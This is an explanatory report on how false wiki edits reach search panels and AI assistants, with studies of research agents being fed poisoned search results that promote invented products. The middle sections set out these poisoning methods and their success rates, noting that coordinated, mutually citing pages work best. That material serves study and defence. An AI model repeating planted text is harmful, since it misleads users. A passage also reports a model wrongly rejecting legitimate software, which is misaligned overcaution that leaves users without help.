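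Wired's *The Real Reason Google Search Labeled the California GOP as Nazis* dates the false edit to 24 May and its removal to 30 May. The panel therefore outlasted the revert, though probably by less than two days. In a statement reproduced in Engadget's *Google search showed ‘Nazism’ as a California Republican Party ideology* (2018), the Wikimedia Foundation said the vandalism was not visible to people reading the article's text. This may explain why editors took six days to remove it from an article about a major political party. Software can still process parts of a page that visitors don't see.

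Poynter (2018) blames a different edit, which someone made at about 7:40 UTC on 31 May and which lasted less than a minute. The earlier edit is a much likelier source, because it gave Google thousands of times as long to copy it. NDTV also puts the one-minute edit on Thursday afternoon, which in California would have been after Vice News saw the panel. (The two accounts would agree if Poynter's time should have been 19:40 UTC, or 12:40 p.m. in California.)

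Google said that its systems normally catch vandalism before it affects search results but had missed this instance. It told Engadget that the panel would have corrected itself once Google "processed the removal from Wikipedia", and that staff had sped this up. The routine update hadn't happened by Thursday morning, and because staff stepped in, it is unclear from this case how long such updates usually take. Quartz thought Google might display stored data for up to a week. It also noticed that Google had removed the panel's entire ideology field, including the accurate entries.

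### Siri, Alexa and Google Home

In November 2018 Apple's voice assistant, Siri, answered questions about Donald Trump with a picture of a penis. USA Today's *Don't ask Siri about Donald Trump today* (2018) reproduced the result on the evening of 22 November, Thanksgiving Day. Vandals had been adding the picture to Trump's Wikipedia article while other editors kept removing it. A Wikipedia administrator told iMore (*Apple swaps Siri to web results when Trump prank whacks Wikipedia*) that the vandalism had gone on for about two hours and five minutes and involved three accounts, two of them compromised.

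The administrator thought Siri was reading Wikipedia in near real time, because its answer changed back and forth with the article. Mayo, in *Siri is currently showing a very NSFW image*, thought it more likely that Siri had copied the page while the false edit was up and hadn't updated its copy since. Both could be partly right. A copy that Apple refreshed every few minutes would also have changed back and forth during the dispute, and copies in different regions could have been updated at different times. Mayo reports that the picture didn't seem to appear everywhere.

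Apple first removed Siri's whole entry for Trump and sent people to web results. The correct Wikipedia data returned later. Meanwhile, Wikipedia had restricted editing of the article to administrators until 24 November. This is one of the clearest cases in which attentive volunteers weren't enough, since Siri was showing the picture while they were repeatedly removing it.

The delay between the edit and the answer was much longer in the Alexa case, at about six months. In December 2019 a British woman asked an Alexa device about the cardiac cycle, the sequence of events in a heartbeat. It replied that the beating of the heart was bad for the planet and told her to kill herself. The Washington Times (2019) found identical wording in the history of Wikipedia's article on the subject. Someone had added it in June 2019, and it was removed within hours.

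Amazon said it had investigated and fixed the error, but didn't explain where Alexa's text came from. Alexa may have used a copy of Wikipedia that Amazon rarely refreshed, or the copy of this one page may have failed to update. The text may also have come from another website that had copied the article. If Amazon refreshed its copy about twice a year, an edit that lasted three hours would have had less than one chance in a thousand of being included. But Wikipedia receives so many edits that some short-lived false ones could still be copied.

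Google Home smart speakers repeated a Wikipedia edit that someone apparently made for a Burger King advertisement. In the television advertisement, released in April 2017, an actor asked Google Home what the Whopper burger was, so that devices in viewers' homes would read out the first line of the burger's Wikipedia article. About a week earlier, according to Adland, an account with a name similar to that of the company's marketing chief had rewritten that line to praise the ingredients.

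The advertisement stopped working after roughly three hours. According to IOL's *Burger King ad threatens to renew debate* (2017), the Google Home speaker then no longer responded to the actor but still read out the first line of the Wikipedia article to anyone else who asked. A company can evidently block one trigger for an answer without changing the answer. The new wording was promotional rather than plainly false, so this case is similar to the others but not the same. It does show that Google Home had picked up a change to Wikipedia within about a week.

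### Cases from 2026

Search products still pick up false edits. In August, Antipov (2026) reported in *Смерть, которой не было* ("The Death That Never Happened") that Google had presented Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as dead. Google's source was a vandal's edit to Wikipedia that had lasted less than an hour.

In another case, on 26 April 2026, a Wikipedia editor mistakenly replaced the photograph of Evan Spiegel, chief executive of Snap, with one of Maxwell Zeff, a reporter for Wired. Zeff (2026) wrote in *Why Does Wikipedia Think I’m Evan Spiegel?* that Google Search and Google's assistant Gemini also showed the wrong photograph, and still did when the article was published on 2 May.

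The editor had found the picture through Google Images, which had presented it as Spiegel, according to Edit History's *What's going on with Evan Spiegel's Wikipedia photo?* (2026). The error had therefore gone from Google to Wikipedia and back to Google. Three days after the change, someone with a temporary account restored the right photograph, but the editor reverted the correction. Zeff then left a complaint on the wrong person's page. The editor learned of the mistake and apologised only after the Wired article appeared.

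The Spiegel case links an error by Gemini, an assistant built on a language model, to a dated edit, but the error was a picture, so the case doesn't show whether Gemini would have repeated a false sentence. Nobody seems to have traced a wrong answer given by ChatGPT, Alexa or Siri in 2025 or 2026 to a particular revision. There also seems to be no clear case involving AI Overviews, the generated summaries that Google places above its search results. Such errors are harder to trace than the older ones because a language model usually rewrites what it reads and may answer differently the next time. The Washington Times could match Alexa's answer to a revision because the wording was identical.

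### What the timings have in common

The table covers the five cases in which the order of events is reasonably clear.

| Case | False edit made | Corrected on Wikipedia | Elsewhere, the error appeared | Elsewhere, the error ended | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seigenthaler biography, 2005 | 26 May | 23 September | Start unknown | About 26 October | Software copied Wikipedia without checking |
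| Google's "Nazism" panel, 2018 | 24 May | 30 May | Start unknown; seen on the morning of 31 May | Later on 31 May | Vandalism got past its checks |
| Siri's picture of Trump, 2018 | About 22 November; hour unknown | Repeatedly, over about two hours | On and off; seen on the evening of 22 November | Soon afterwards; hour unknown | None found |
| Alexa on the cardiac cycle, 2019 | June; day unknown | Within hours | Start unknown; reported in December | By 26 December | An error, since fixed; no cause given |
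| Spiegel photograph, 2026 | 26 April | On or after 2 May; exact time unknown | Start unclear; still there on 2 May | Unknown | None found |

None of the rows include the time when the page was copied, because only the companies could provide it. For the Google panel, outsiders can tell only that the page was probably copied between 24 and 30 May.

In the four cases with a known end, the error disappeared after a complaint or press coverage. The delays in the table therefore show how long it took for somebody to object and the company to react. Without that attention, some of these copies would presumably have lasted longer.

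### Why the cases can't give a rate

Some errors that look like Wikipedia vandalism may have another cause. In October 2017 Siri told people that Bulgaria's national anthem was "Despacito", a pop song by Luis Fonsi and Daddy Yankee. International Business Times' *Siri mistakenly said the national anthem of Bulgaria is 'Despacito'* reported that the answer came with a description of the song from Wikipedia, which made a false edit an obvious possible cause. But Refinery29 (2017) reported that CNET and Mashable had looked for an edit that would explain the answer and found none, and that Apple hadn't replied to either site. Apple fixed the answer within about a day. iDrop News' *Siri Believed Smash-Hit ‘Despacito’ Was Bulgaria’s National Anthem* mentions another theory, that the error was left over from Microsoft's Bing, which Siri had just stopped using for web searches. Without a matching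 revision, the case shouldn't count as a false edit that reached an assistant.

Far more cases probably go unreported. Anyone who sees a major party described as Nazi knows that something is wrong and may take a screenshot. If a panel wrongly gave 1958 as the founding year of Tarnbrook Scales, hardly anyone would notice, and no newspaper would report it.

Wrong copies that last a long time are also more likely to make the news. If, for example, there is a 1% chance each day that somebody notices a wrong copy and tells a journalist, a copy that lasts 100 days has a 63% chance of becoming news. The six months in the Alexa case may therefore be unusually long, even among false edits that assistants have copied.

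Calculating a rate would also require counting all the edits that could have reached a product and the people who saw the ones that did. Moore (2018), in *Nazi Slur in Google Search Results the Tip of the Iceberg*, complained that only Google knew how many people had seen the California panel. A Wikimedia spokesperson told Poynter that the Foundation had no data on trends in vandalism intended to manipulate other platforms.

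Google told Poynter that more than 99.9% of the Wikipedia edits that show up in its panels are not vandalism. Wikimedia estimated at the time that about 2.5% of all daily edits were vandalism. If both figures described the same mix of edits, Wikipedia's reverts and Google's checks would together have kept out at least 96% of vandalism. Even so, if 100,000 edits a day reached the panels (an invented figure), as many as 100 of them could be vandalism. The 99.9% also presumably includes false edits that nobody has noticed.

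## Do AI assistants repeat false text once they retrieve it?

AI assistants often repeat false text once they retrieve it, but the rate depends on the model and on what else the search returns. In the most detailed test, research agents built on an older OpenAI model named an invented product or service in 38–51% of the runs in which a search had returned the altered page. In a test of 13 newer models, the rate ranged from zero to 31%. Both tests used invented recommendations, which other pages rarely contradict. A changed fact, such as Tarnbrook's founding year, is a different problem that fewer researchers have studied.

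### Invented restaurants and dating apps

Zhang and colleagues tested three freely available research agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, on 176 questions covering 11 topics. Most of the questions were requests for advice, such as where to have brunch in Detroit or which dating app suits a divorced man over 50. All three searched Google and wrote their reports with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

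For each topic, the researchers invented something to recommend, such as a Mexican restaurant near Austin called Sol Azteca, and wrote about 13 words promoting it. Their software intercepted the search results and added the false text to the extract from one chosen page, leaving the live web unchanged. The agent received the text only if a search returned that page.

The table separates exposure (the altered text reached the agent), citation of the altered page and mention of the invented item.

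| One altered page per topic | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure, all runs | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
| Citation, all runs | 60.6% | 55.2% | 34.4% |
| Mention, all runs | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |
| Mention, exposed runs only | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |

The last row is the mention rate divided by the exposure rate. The paper's abstract describes this 38–51% as a citation rate, but the results show it is the mention rate among exposed runs. No report from an unexposed run named an invented item, so the agents weren't producing these names by chance.

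The exposure rates are high partly because the researchers altered pages they knew the agents' searches often returned. Agents would retrieve an ordinary page much less often. The last row is more useful for other cases because it covers only what happens after an agent retrieves the text.

A citation to the altered page was a poor sign that an agent had used the false text. Co-STORM keeps every search extract in its notes. It cited the altered page in every exposed run but named the invented item in only half of them. OmniThink keeps only the passages that most closely match the section it is writing, which removed some of the false text before the model wrote the report.

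A search extract has only about 25 words, so 13 extra words are about a third of what the agent reads from that page. The researchers therefore repeated the test with whole Reddit threads (typically about 1,000 words), adding about 130 words to the end of three threads per topic. The agents still named the invented item in 30–53% of exposed runs, although the false text was at most 4% of everything they retrieved. Placing a false passage in a long page doesn't reliably keep agents from repeating it, at least when the passage is a full paragraph of praise.

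The rate also varied by topic. STORM named an invented roadside assistance company in every exposed run and an invented cryptocurrency in none. The researchers suspect that an unfamiliar breakdown service fits easily into a discussion of alternatives, while the model is more cautious about an unknown currency. The groups had only 11 and 22 questions.

After an early version of the paper became public, moderators of Reddit forums on medical supplements reported similar manipulation there. The researchers then ran 460 questions about supplements through Co-STORM, with an invented compound in the search extracts. The agent received the false text in 99 runs, and the compound appeared in 46 of the resulting reports. That is 10% of all runs, but 46% of those in which the agent received the false text. The 46% figure is close to Co-STORM's rate in the main test.

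### Detecting or blocking the false text

Some filters try to catch unnatural text by discarding passages with high perplexity, which means that a language model predicts them poorly. Zhang and colleagues tried three filters of this general kind on 300 altered and 300 unaltered extracts. The altered extracts scored lower on average, because a language model had written the false text, making it more fluent than the typical forum post. Discarding high-scoring passages would therefore have removed honest posts and kept the false text. Even if the filters had flagged low scores instead, the best method would have picked the altered extract from a random pair only about two times in three. The 1958 edit would be even harder to catch this way, because changing one digit hardly affects how the sentence reads.

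The researchers also checked whether the finished reports looked suspicious. They compared each affected report with one the same agent wrote for the same question without the false text. On a scale where 1 means identical meaning, the similarity averaged 0.86 to 0.89, higher than the 0.72 to 0.80 between unaltered reports on the same topic. This comparison makes the effect of the false text look somewhat smaller than it was, because the unaltered reports answered differently worded questions. Two unaltered reports on the same question would have been a stricter baseline. In practice, however, an assistant's maker wouldn't have a clean report to compare with.

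Blocking user-written sites keeps their false text from reaching the agent. When the researchers blocked eight of them, including Reddit and Wikipedia, Co-STORM retrieved 10.2 pages per question instead of 12.5. The quality of its reports, which another language model scored from 1 to 5, fell only from 4.30 to 4.26. The researchers still conclude that blocking makes reports worse, arguing that the scores mostly reflect how well the model writes and don't capture the loss of first-hand experience. Their test also provides little evidence of how blocking Wikipedia alone would affect report quality, because the agents retrieved so little of it.

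The researchers estimated that using a language model to screen each extract for manipulation would add 7–11% to the number of times an agent calls its model if only user-written pages were screened, and 33–61% if every page were. They didn't test how well this screening would work.

### How much of this applies to wikis?

The results are mainly about forum posts. User-written pages made up 17–23% of the pages the three agents retrieved, and more than half of those user-written pages were on Reddit. Wikipedia was in a catch-all group with Instagram, TikTok, Medium and Quora, which together made up 1.3–1.6% of retrieved pages.

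The questions are another reason for caution. A request for a good restaurant has many acceptable answers, so an agent can add Sol Azteca to its list without contradicting anything. A question about when Tarnbrook began has one right answer, which the company's own website may give. But a wrong year is easier to repeat than a recommendation, because the agent only has to copy a number.

Zhang and colleagues also assumed that the false text was still on the page when the search engine copied it. They didn't measure how long such text survives moderation or how search results change over time. On a wiki, a volunteer or bot may well have removed the text by then.

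The researchers could study the commercial agents only through their citations, because a full test would have required publishing false text on the live web, which they considered unethical. On the same 176 questions, 12.1% of the citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research led to user-written pages, compared with 0.4% (three out of 748) from OpenAI's Deep Research. OpenAI's agent may read pages that it doesn't cite, so its lower rate doesn't prove that it is safer. The group that includes Wikipedia made up about 1.2% of all Gemini's citations.

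Political questions may lead assistants to use more sources that outsiders can change. In *Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities in Generative Engines*, Mochizuki, Komatsu and colleagues (2025) classified the sources that assistants cited about political parties in Japan and the United States. About 30% of citations went to sources where it is easy to add content. Zhang and colleagues report the study's range as 7–30% for GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Primary sources, such as a party's own website, made up 60–65% of citations for Japan but only 25–45% for the United States. Mochizuki and colleagues therefore consider answers about American politics more exposed to manipulation.

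*Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes* (2026), a later study of three models in both countries, found that citation patterns depended on the model and the party in question. The political views of the person asking had no consistent effect. All these figures describe how often an assistant relies on sources that someone could alter, not how often those sources contain anything false.

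### Thirteen newer models

GPT-4o-mini is a poor predictor of how newer models behave. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 later models on 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. The study replaced either the top search result or the top three with pages promoting a chosen product or service, and counted how often the model recommended it.

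Claude Sonnet 4.6 never repeated false text it had retrieved, and GPT-5.4-mini did so in 0.8% of cases. Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash had the highest rates, at 25.8% and 31.4%. The average across all 13 models was 13.4%.

The two most resistant models seem to have avoided the false recommendations in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged some results as looking coordinated and based its answer on the others. GPT-5.4-mini searched less and probably relied more on what it had learned in training. Relying on training would protect someone asking about Tarnbrook only if the model had already learned the right year, which is doubtful for a small maker of balances.

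Neither model did well in every test. Chen and colleagues also asked about add-ons for AI agent software, where accepting a recommendation means installing something. GPT-5.4-mini accepted invented add-ons in 17 of 18 cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted none, but in a related test with no false pages, it wrongly rejected a real program called OpenClaw, or the option of using its add-ons, in eight of ten cases. An assistant can therefore avoid repeating false claims through a general tendency to reject claims, including true ones.

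The study assumes that the attacker can't edit Wikipedia, so its false pages are all ones an outsider could publish. The closest it comes to testing a single false wiki page is one result that appears to come from an established institution. The models recommended the product in 14% of those cases on average. The average was 25% when three apparently independent pages agreed, and 37% when those pages also cited one another.

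Chen and colleagues tested the effect of agreement between sources on Gemini 3 Flash. Showing the model the same institutional page two or three times made little difference, but increasing the number of different sources that supported the product from one to three raised the success rate from 39% to 77%. The position of the false pages in the search results had no significant effect.

Circular citation can create this kind of agreement, as in the case of Alan MacMasters and the toaster. *EchoSpec* (2026) cites an earlier finding that research agents treat paraphrased copies of a false claim as independent sources. Its own experiments add such copies to a stored collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages that also has passages with the right answers.

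Telling models to be careful helped somewhat. Chen and colleagues instructed three of the more vulnerable models to scrutinise sources and check claims against each other. Gemini 3 Flash's rate fell from 31.4% to 24.6%, and that of MiniMax-M2.7, a Chinese model, fell from 17.4% to 6.1%.

### One wrong fact on a good page

The statements around a subtle alteration are true, so an assistant that checks a sample of them may trust the page more. In *VEX-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had seven language models write false or misleading articles by several methods, two of which told the model to change exactly one fact in a real article. An AI fact-checker with web search found support for 76% of the claims in the articles from one of these two methods and 83% from the other, compared with about 96% in the originals.

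The fact-checker split each article into 10 to 20 claims, so one false claim would normally cause a smaller drop. Either the models changed more than they were told to, or the false fact affected several claims. Most of each article was still accurate, and a language model acting as judge rated these articles highly for how authoritative their sources seemed.

Running the fact-checker across the whole benchmark cost about 18 US cents per article, 12 times as much as generating the article. Huang and colleagues measured how credible the articles looked and how much work it would take to check them, but didn't test whether an assistant would repeat the altered fact.

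The closest test of that is *Where's Waldo?* (Ki, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which gave eight models two Wikipedia articles on the same subject, one in English and the other in French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Bengali. The other-language article contained a fact missing from the English one. The researchers added a conflicting version of that fact to their copy of the English article, changing a name, date, number or similar detail, and asked the same question in both languages. They used only facts newer than the model's training data and questions the model got wrong without the articles, so it had to rely on the two pages.

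The models mostly followed the article in the language of the question. When the false version was in the English article, the share of answers that gave the original fact was on average 55.7 percentage points higher for questions in the other article's language than for questions in English. The models also favored the article in the question's language when the researchers put the false version in the other-language article instead. Given the same two articles, GPT-5.5 then gave the original fact 76.5% of the time when asked in English and 20.4% of the time when asked in the other language.

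When the English article lacked the fact, the five larger models usually found it in the other article, whichever language the question was in. A false statement therefore did much more harm than a missing one. If someone asks about Tarnbrook in English and the English article wrongly gives 1958, a correct German article may not help much, even if the assistant retrieves both.

The test was deliberately hard, because the models had two sources that seemed equally reliable and no other information to help them choose. An assistant that searches the web might find several English pages that give 1968. The models are also no longer new. GPT-5.5, the most recent OpenAI model in either this test or Chen and colleagues' study, came out in April 2026.

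Ki and colleagues reduced the effect by giving three small models extra training, which cut the gap from about 60 points to less than two. However, the researchers had already marked the right answer in the training examples. Without a marked answer, an assistant that finds 1958 on one page and 1968 on another would have to look for more evidence. *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (2026) tests agents on a task of this kind, using a copy of Wikipedia. The agents review flagged edits, some of which make plausible claims that other articles contradict, and have to open three or four articles to judge each case properly.

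## Are small language editions and specialist wikis checked less well?

Most small Wikipedias have far fewer people to check edits than English Wikipedia, and an abandoned wiki may have none. But a shortage of checkers is only part of the problem. One of the three best-known failures outside English Wikipedia happened on a very large edition, and administrators caused another. Assistants have less reason to open a page that few people read, unless it is the only one that answers the question.

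### People per article

The *List of Wikipedias* on Meta-Wiki, the site where Wikimedia's volunteers coordinate their work, covers 348 active editions. The figures below are from mid-2026, and the last two columns show the number of articles per person.

| Edition | Articles | Active users | Administrators | Articles per active user | Articles per administrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7,217,911 | 250,730 | 813 | 29 | 8,900 |
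| German | 3,140,453 | 32,882 | 160 | 96 | 19,600 |
| Chinese | 1,546,946 | 14,173 | 61 | 109 | 25,400 |
| Croatian | 234,597 | 910 | 14 | 258 | 16,800 |
| Scots | 34,256 | 117 | 3 | 293 | 11,400 |
| Xhosa | 2,507 | 94 | 1 | 27 | 2,500 |
| Cebuano | 6,115,368 | 210 | 6 | 29,100 | 1,019,000 |

These ratios, which put the Xhosa edition slightly ahead of the English one, are a misleading measure of staffing because an active user is anyone with an account who has made at least one edit in the past 30 days. If each of Xhosa's 94 active users made only one edit in that time, about three people a day would be editing, and a false edit made in the evening might go unseen until morning. The count also includes volunteers from other wikis, even if they only reverted one piece of spam. More than half of all editions have fewer than 100 active users, and at least four have no administrator.

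The second-largest edition of Wikipedia is in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines. Bots wrote most of its articles, many of them about minor places, so it has millions of pages but very few editors. Counting discussion pages and other pages that aren't articles, the average page there has had about three edits, compared with 21 on English Wikipedia. Each edit is a chance for somebody to notice an old mistake, as happened with the invented claim about David Hume's wrestling. But a bot-written article about a small river probably attracts few vandals, so the ratio of 29,100 articles per active user makes the edition look more exposed than it is.

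The table doesn't count bots, and a count wouldn't help much unless it separated bots that write articles from bots that revert vandalism. ClueBot NG patrols only English Wikipedia. Other editions depend on their own anti-vandalism bots, if anyone has built them, or on Automoderator, if their community has switched it on.

All of this evidence measures capacity to check edits, not how long false edits last. A tiny wiki with one devoted administrator could still remove them quickly. The dump study's comparison of languages doesn't provide removal times either, since it mostly reflects how predictable each edition's dump was.

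### Patrol by people who can't read the page

Small editions get some help from outside. Volunteers on the Small Wiki Monitoring Team watch a combined feed of edits from many wikis, and some can use rollback on every Wikimedia wiki. Stewards, a small group elected by volunteers from across the projects, can block accounts or delete pages where no local administrator is available.

Most of these patrollers can't read most of the languages they watch. They can still recognise a blanked page, a string of random letters, an English obscenity in a Xhosa article or a link to a site that spammers have been adding elsewhere. They can also follow one account from wiki to wiki, which local editors seldom do. These are mostly cases of obvious vandalism, which a global patroller may catch nearly as well as a local one.

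A false sentence in good Xhosa is much harder to catch. A patroller can use machine translation to learn roughly what the sentence means, but not whether it is true, and the sources may be in Xhosa too. Anyone can see that 1968 has become 1958 in any language, but a patroller who has never heard of Tarnbrook Scales, can't read the footnote and has hundreds of other edits to check will probably let the change pass. Reverting every unexplained date change would remove many honest corrections, which could drive away contributors that a wiki with a few dozen editors needs.

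### A silver mine that never existed

Chinese Wikipedia has more than 14,000 active users, so it is not a small edition, yet one of the largest hoaxes in Wikipedia's history lasted there for over ten years. An editor known as Zhemao created 206 articles, mostly about medieval Russia, and added to hundreds more, according to Sixth Tone's *She Spent a Decade Writing Fake Russian History. Wikipedia Just Noticed*. She began in 2010 with false stories about the Chinese official Heshen and turned to Russia in 2012.

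Many of the articles concerned a large, fictitious silver mine at Kashin, supposedly worked by 30,000 slaves and 10,000 freedmen, and the wars that Moscow and the principality of Tver supposedly fought over it. Kashin is a real town, and Moscow and Tver were rivals. Sixth Tone at first assumed that the town was invented too and had to publish a correction, which suggests how hard it was to separate the true details from the false ones.

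Chinese Wikipedia's editors failed to catch Zhemao because they lacked the knowledge to verify her claims. They checked that her articles had sources and weren't obvious plagiarism, but hardly anyone could compare a claim about medieval Tver with a Russian book. Zhemao posed as a scholar of Russian history, used at least four other accounts, and had them vouch for one another. In early 2022, another editor gave her an award for her work. Adding more patrollers with the same knowledge would probably not have exposed her.

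Yifan, a novelist looking for ideas, found the hoax by checking further than most readers do. The Russian articles on the same events were shorter than the Chinese ones or didn't exist, and a footnote about medieval mining cited a paper on automated mining in the 21st century. He published his findings in June 2022. By 17 June editors had deleted most of the invented articles, but they warned that false information might already have spread to other platforms. It had spread within Wikipedia, where volunteers had translated one of the hoaxer's most admired articles, about Soviet deportations of Chinese people, into English, Arabic and Russian.

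An assistant could in principle repeat Yifan's first check and ask why a Russian mine has a long article in Chinese and none in Russian. But if it answered a Chinese question from the Chinese article alone, it would have found hundreds of pages that supported each other.

### Scots that isn't Scots

In August 2020 a Reddit user pointed out that an American teenager who didn't speak Scots had written more than 20,000 of the Scots Wikipedia's articles. Much of the text was English with altered spellings and words picked from an online dictionary, though hardly any of the facts were false. The teenager had started at 12, meant well, and had become one of the edition's administrators.

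Every edit was openly visible in the page histories under one name for about seven years, and anyone fluent in Scots could have seen the problem within a paragraph. But the site had too few fluent speakers, and its most productive editor was also one of those responsible for checking. Patrollers from outside couldn't have helped, because mock Scots looks much like real Scots to someone who doesn't know the language.

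The harm to an assistant's answers also differs. Such an article may well give the right date for a Scottish king's death, but a model that learned Scots partly from these pages may offer words that no Scots speaker uses when someone asks how to say something in the language. Wikipedia makes up much of the available text in many small languages, so there may be little good writing to outweigh the bad.

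### When administrators protect the error

On Croatian Wikipedia, administrators who could have removed false text kept it in place. A group of them controlled the edition from about 2011 to 2020 and used it to promote a nationalist version of history. For example, articles played down the crimes of the Ustaše, the fascist movement that ruled Croatia during the Second World War, and described its Jasenovac concentration camp in milder terms. Editors who objected had their changes reverted and their accounts blocked.

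Croatian newspapers reported on the takeover in 2013, and the education minister advised students to use other sources. But each Wikipedia largely governs itself, and stewards are reluctant to overrule a local community on what its articles should say. The administrators also appeared to have local support, but some of it came from extra accounts that their group controlled. The wider Wikimedia community banned the leading administrator only in late 2020, and a study commissioned by the Wikimedia Foundation described the takeover in 2021.

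Removal times would have been a misleading measure of how well Croatian Wikipedia was checked. An editor who corrected an article on Jasenovac might have seen the old text return within minutes. In the page history, this looks the same as the prompt removal of a bad edit, so a study of reverts would have counted the correction as damage and its removal as a success. The number of administrators would also have been misleading. Croatian Wikipedia now has 14, more per article than the German edition, but during those years each additional member of the group made correction harder.

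### Machine translation and the end of Greenlandic Wikipedia

The Scots contributor wrote thousands of articles by hand, but machine translation lets someone who doesn't know a language produce text in it far faster, and small editions have few readers who can spot the mistakes. In September 2025 MIT Technology Review reported that volunteers on four African-language editions estimated that 40–60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations. An uncorrected translation isn't necessarily a bad one, but translation software tends to be weakest in the languages with the least text to train on.

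Greenlandic Wikipedia closed on 27 September 2025 after its administrator, Kenneth Wehr, asked for the closure. People who didn't speak Greenlandic had written nearly all of its articles, many apparently using machine translation, and Wehr had found almost no Greenlanders who wanted to take over. The Cree edition closed on the same day. Closing an edition removes its articles from the public site, but not from old dumps or trained models.

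Developers train translation software partly on Wikipedia, so a bad translation published there can become an example for the next version of the software, which may then repeat the error. Companies rarely disclose how much of their training text came from each edition, so it is hard to say how much this has damaged any particular language.

Translation can also copy a false fact into an edition where nobody made a false edit. Suppose someone translates the Tarnbrook article into Welsh while the English version gives 1958. A volunteer restores 1968 an hour later, but the Welsh article keeps the error until somebody notices it there. The Welsh edition has 168 active users for about 284,000 articles. An assistant that read both articles would find two different years. If the question was in Welsh, it might well prefer the wrong one, as the models in Ki and colleagues' test tended to do.

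### Wikis outside Wikimedia

Wikimedia's global patrollers don't cover wikis run by other organisations. The largest host is Fandom, a company whose sites let fans write about games, films and television series. Each community there has its own administrators and rules, and a volunteer team deals with spam and vandalism across the whole platform. A wiki about a popular game may have dozens of people who would spot a wrong detail at once, while one about a series that ended fifteen years ago may have none.

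Software projects often keep their documentation on a wiki. One of the better known is ArchWiki, the manual for the operating system Arch Linux, which people all over the world rely on. ArchWiki's *Statistics* shows that 158 users made at least one edit in the 30 days to 13 November 2026. That is about as many active editors as the Welsh Wikipedia has. ArchWiki also has 76 users with 1,000 or more edits in total. The two groups together contain only 219 different people, so only 15 of the 76 had edited in those 30 days.

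A software wiki does have one advantage over an encyclopedia. Someone who follows a wrong instruction usually finds out because the program doesn't start, and may then fix the page, whereas someone who reads a false founding year gets no such signal. Errors probably last longest where the instructions still work but do something slightly different from what the page claims, or where the software has changed and few people use the old version.

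Company wikis usually restrict who can edit instead of patrolling edits. If only employees can edit, an outsider can't plant false information, but an employee's honest mistake may stay up for years because no one is assigned to check. For workplace assistants that search these wikis, the main source of errors is outdated pages.

Abandoned wikis are the extreme case. They are still online and search engines can index them, but nobody reads the list of recent changes. Unless the owner has locked the wiki, people can still add false edits, which can stay up for as long as the site does.

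These activity counts don't measure how quickly false edits are removed. The five-minute median for reverts comes from English Wikipedia, which has bots and a quarter of a million active users, and there is no good reason to expect the same speed on a fan wiki or a software manual. Most of these sites keep dated page histories like Wikipedia's, so researchers could measure their reverts in the same way, though they would also miss errors that nobody notices.

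### Grokipedia, where a model does the checking

Grokipedia looks like Wikipedia but isn't strictly a wiki, because readers can't change its pages. xAI, the AI company Elon Musk founded, launched it on 27 October 2025 with about 885,000 articles, and by August 2026 it had more than six million. xAI's language model, Grok, writes the articles and decides on changes to them.

DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, describe how Grokipedia's edit review is supposed to work. A reader highlights a passage and suggests a change through a form. Grok marks the suggestion as approved or rejected, and the site then applies approved changes to the article. Each article has a public log of suggestions and decisions. In the first few months, the median decision took about three minutes, according to data from the Tow Center for Digital Journalism.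 Grok also proposes changes itself. Two automated accounts made 57.8% of the suggestions DiResta and Robertson collected.

Grok's three minutes to review a suggestion is faster than the median revert on English Wikipedia, but it covers approvals as well as refusals. Grok accepted 76.5% of the suggestions labelled as factual updates. Many were no doubt correct, but the Tow Center also found spam, vandalism and political manipulation among the submissions. When Grok accepted a false change, no volunteer with a watchlist could undo it, so someone had to submit a correction for the same model to review.

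Decisions on readers' suggested edits to Grokipedia stopped on 24 April 2026. DiResta and Robertson examined 225,496 suggestions across 34,519 pages and found no decisions from the following three months and 13,002 suggestions still unresolved. These included requests to add that SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, had sold shares to the public on 12 June. The researchers also compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after 24 April, to check whether articles were changing in some other way, and found the text of every page unchanged. As of 5 August, xAI hadn't explained the halt.

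When an encyclopedia is frozen, nobody can add new false claims or remove old ones. This includes false claims that came from Wikipedia, since many of Grokipedia's first articles were close copies of Wikipedia's. If xAI copied the Tarnbrook article while it gave the wrong year, 1958, a reader who suggested the right one in May would still have been waiting for the correction in August.

The log has also become less useful for tracing errors, because its old entries can change in a way that Wikipedia's page histories don't. After xAI apparently rewrote much of the site on 14 March, many suggestions that Grok had accepted began to appear as rejected, because the passages they referred to no longer existed. Nine of ten early edits to the article on the actress Prunella Scales are now marked as rejected, although their content seems to be in the article.

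There is reason to be wary of text that differs from Wikipedia's. PolitiFact reviewed a sample of articles and found that the new material lacked references, cited references that didn't support it, or introduced misleading or opinionated claims.

### How often assistants cite it

In January, Hart (2026) collected figures from several marketing firms for The Verge report *ChatGPT isn’t the only chatbot pulling answers from Elon Musk’s Grokipedia*. One firm, Ahrefs, put 13.6 million prompts to ChatGPT and found Grokipedia in more than 263,000 answers (1.9%) and English Wikipedia in 2.9 million (21%). Google's Gemini cited Grokipedia in about 8,600 of 9.5 million answers, and Perplexity cited it in two of 14 million.

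Another firm, Profound, put Grokipedia at only 0.01–0.02% of ChatGPT's citations. Part of the difference is that Ahrefs counted answers and Profound counted links. But that would explain the whole difference only if the average answer had about 100 links or more, so the two firms probably looked at very different questions. Ahrefs counted again in March and found about 356,000 citations to Grokipedia across several AI products, against roughly 25 million to Wikipedia. All these counts were made before the freeze, and search engines may now favor Grokipedia less because it no longer updates.

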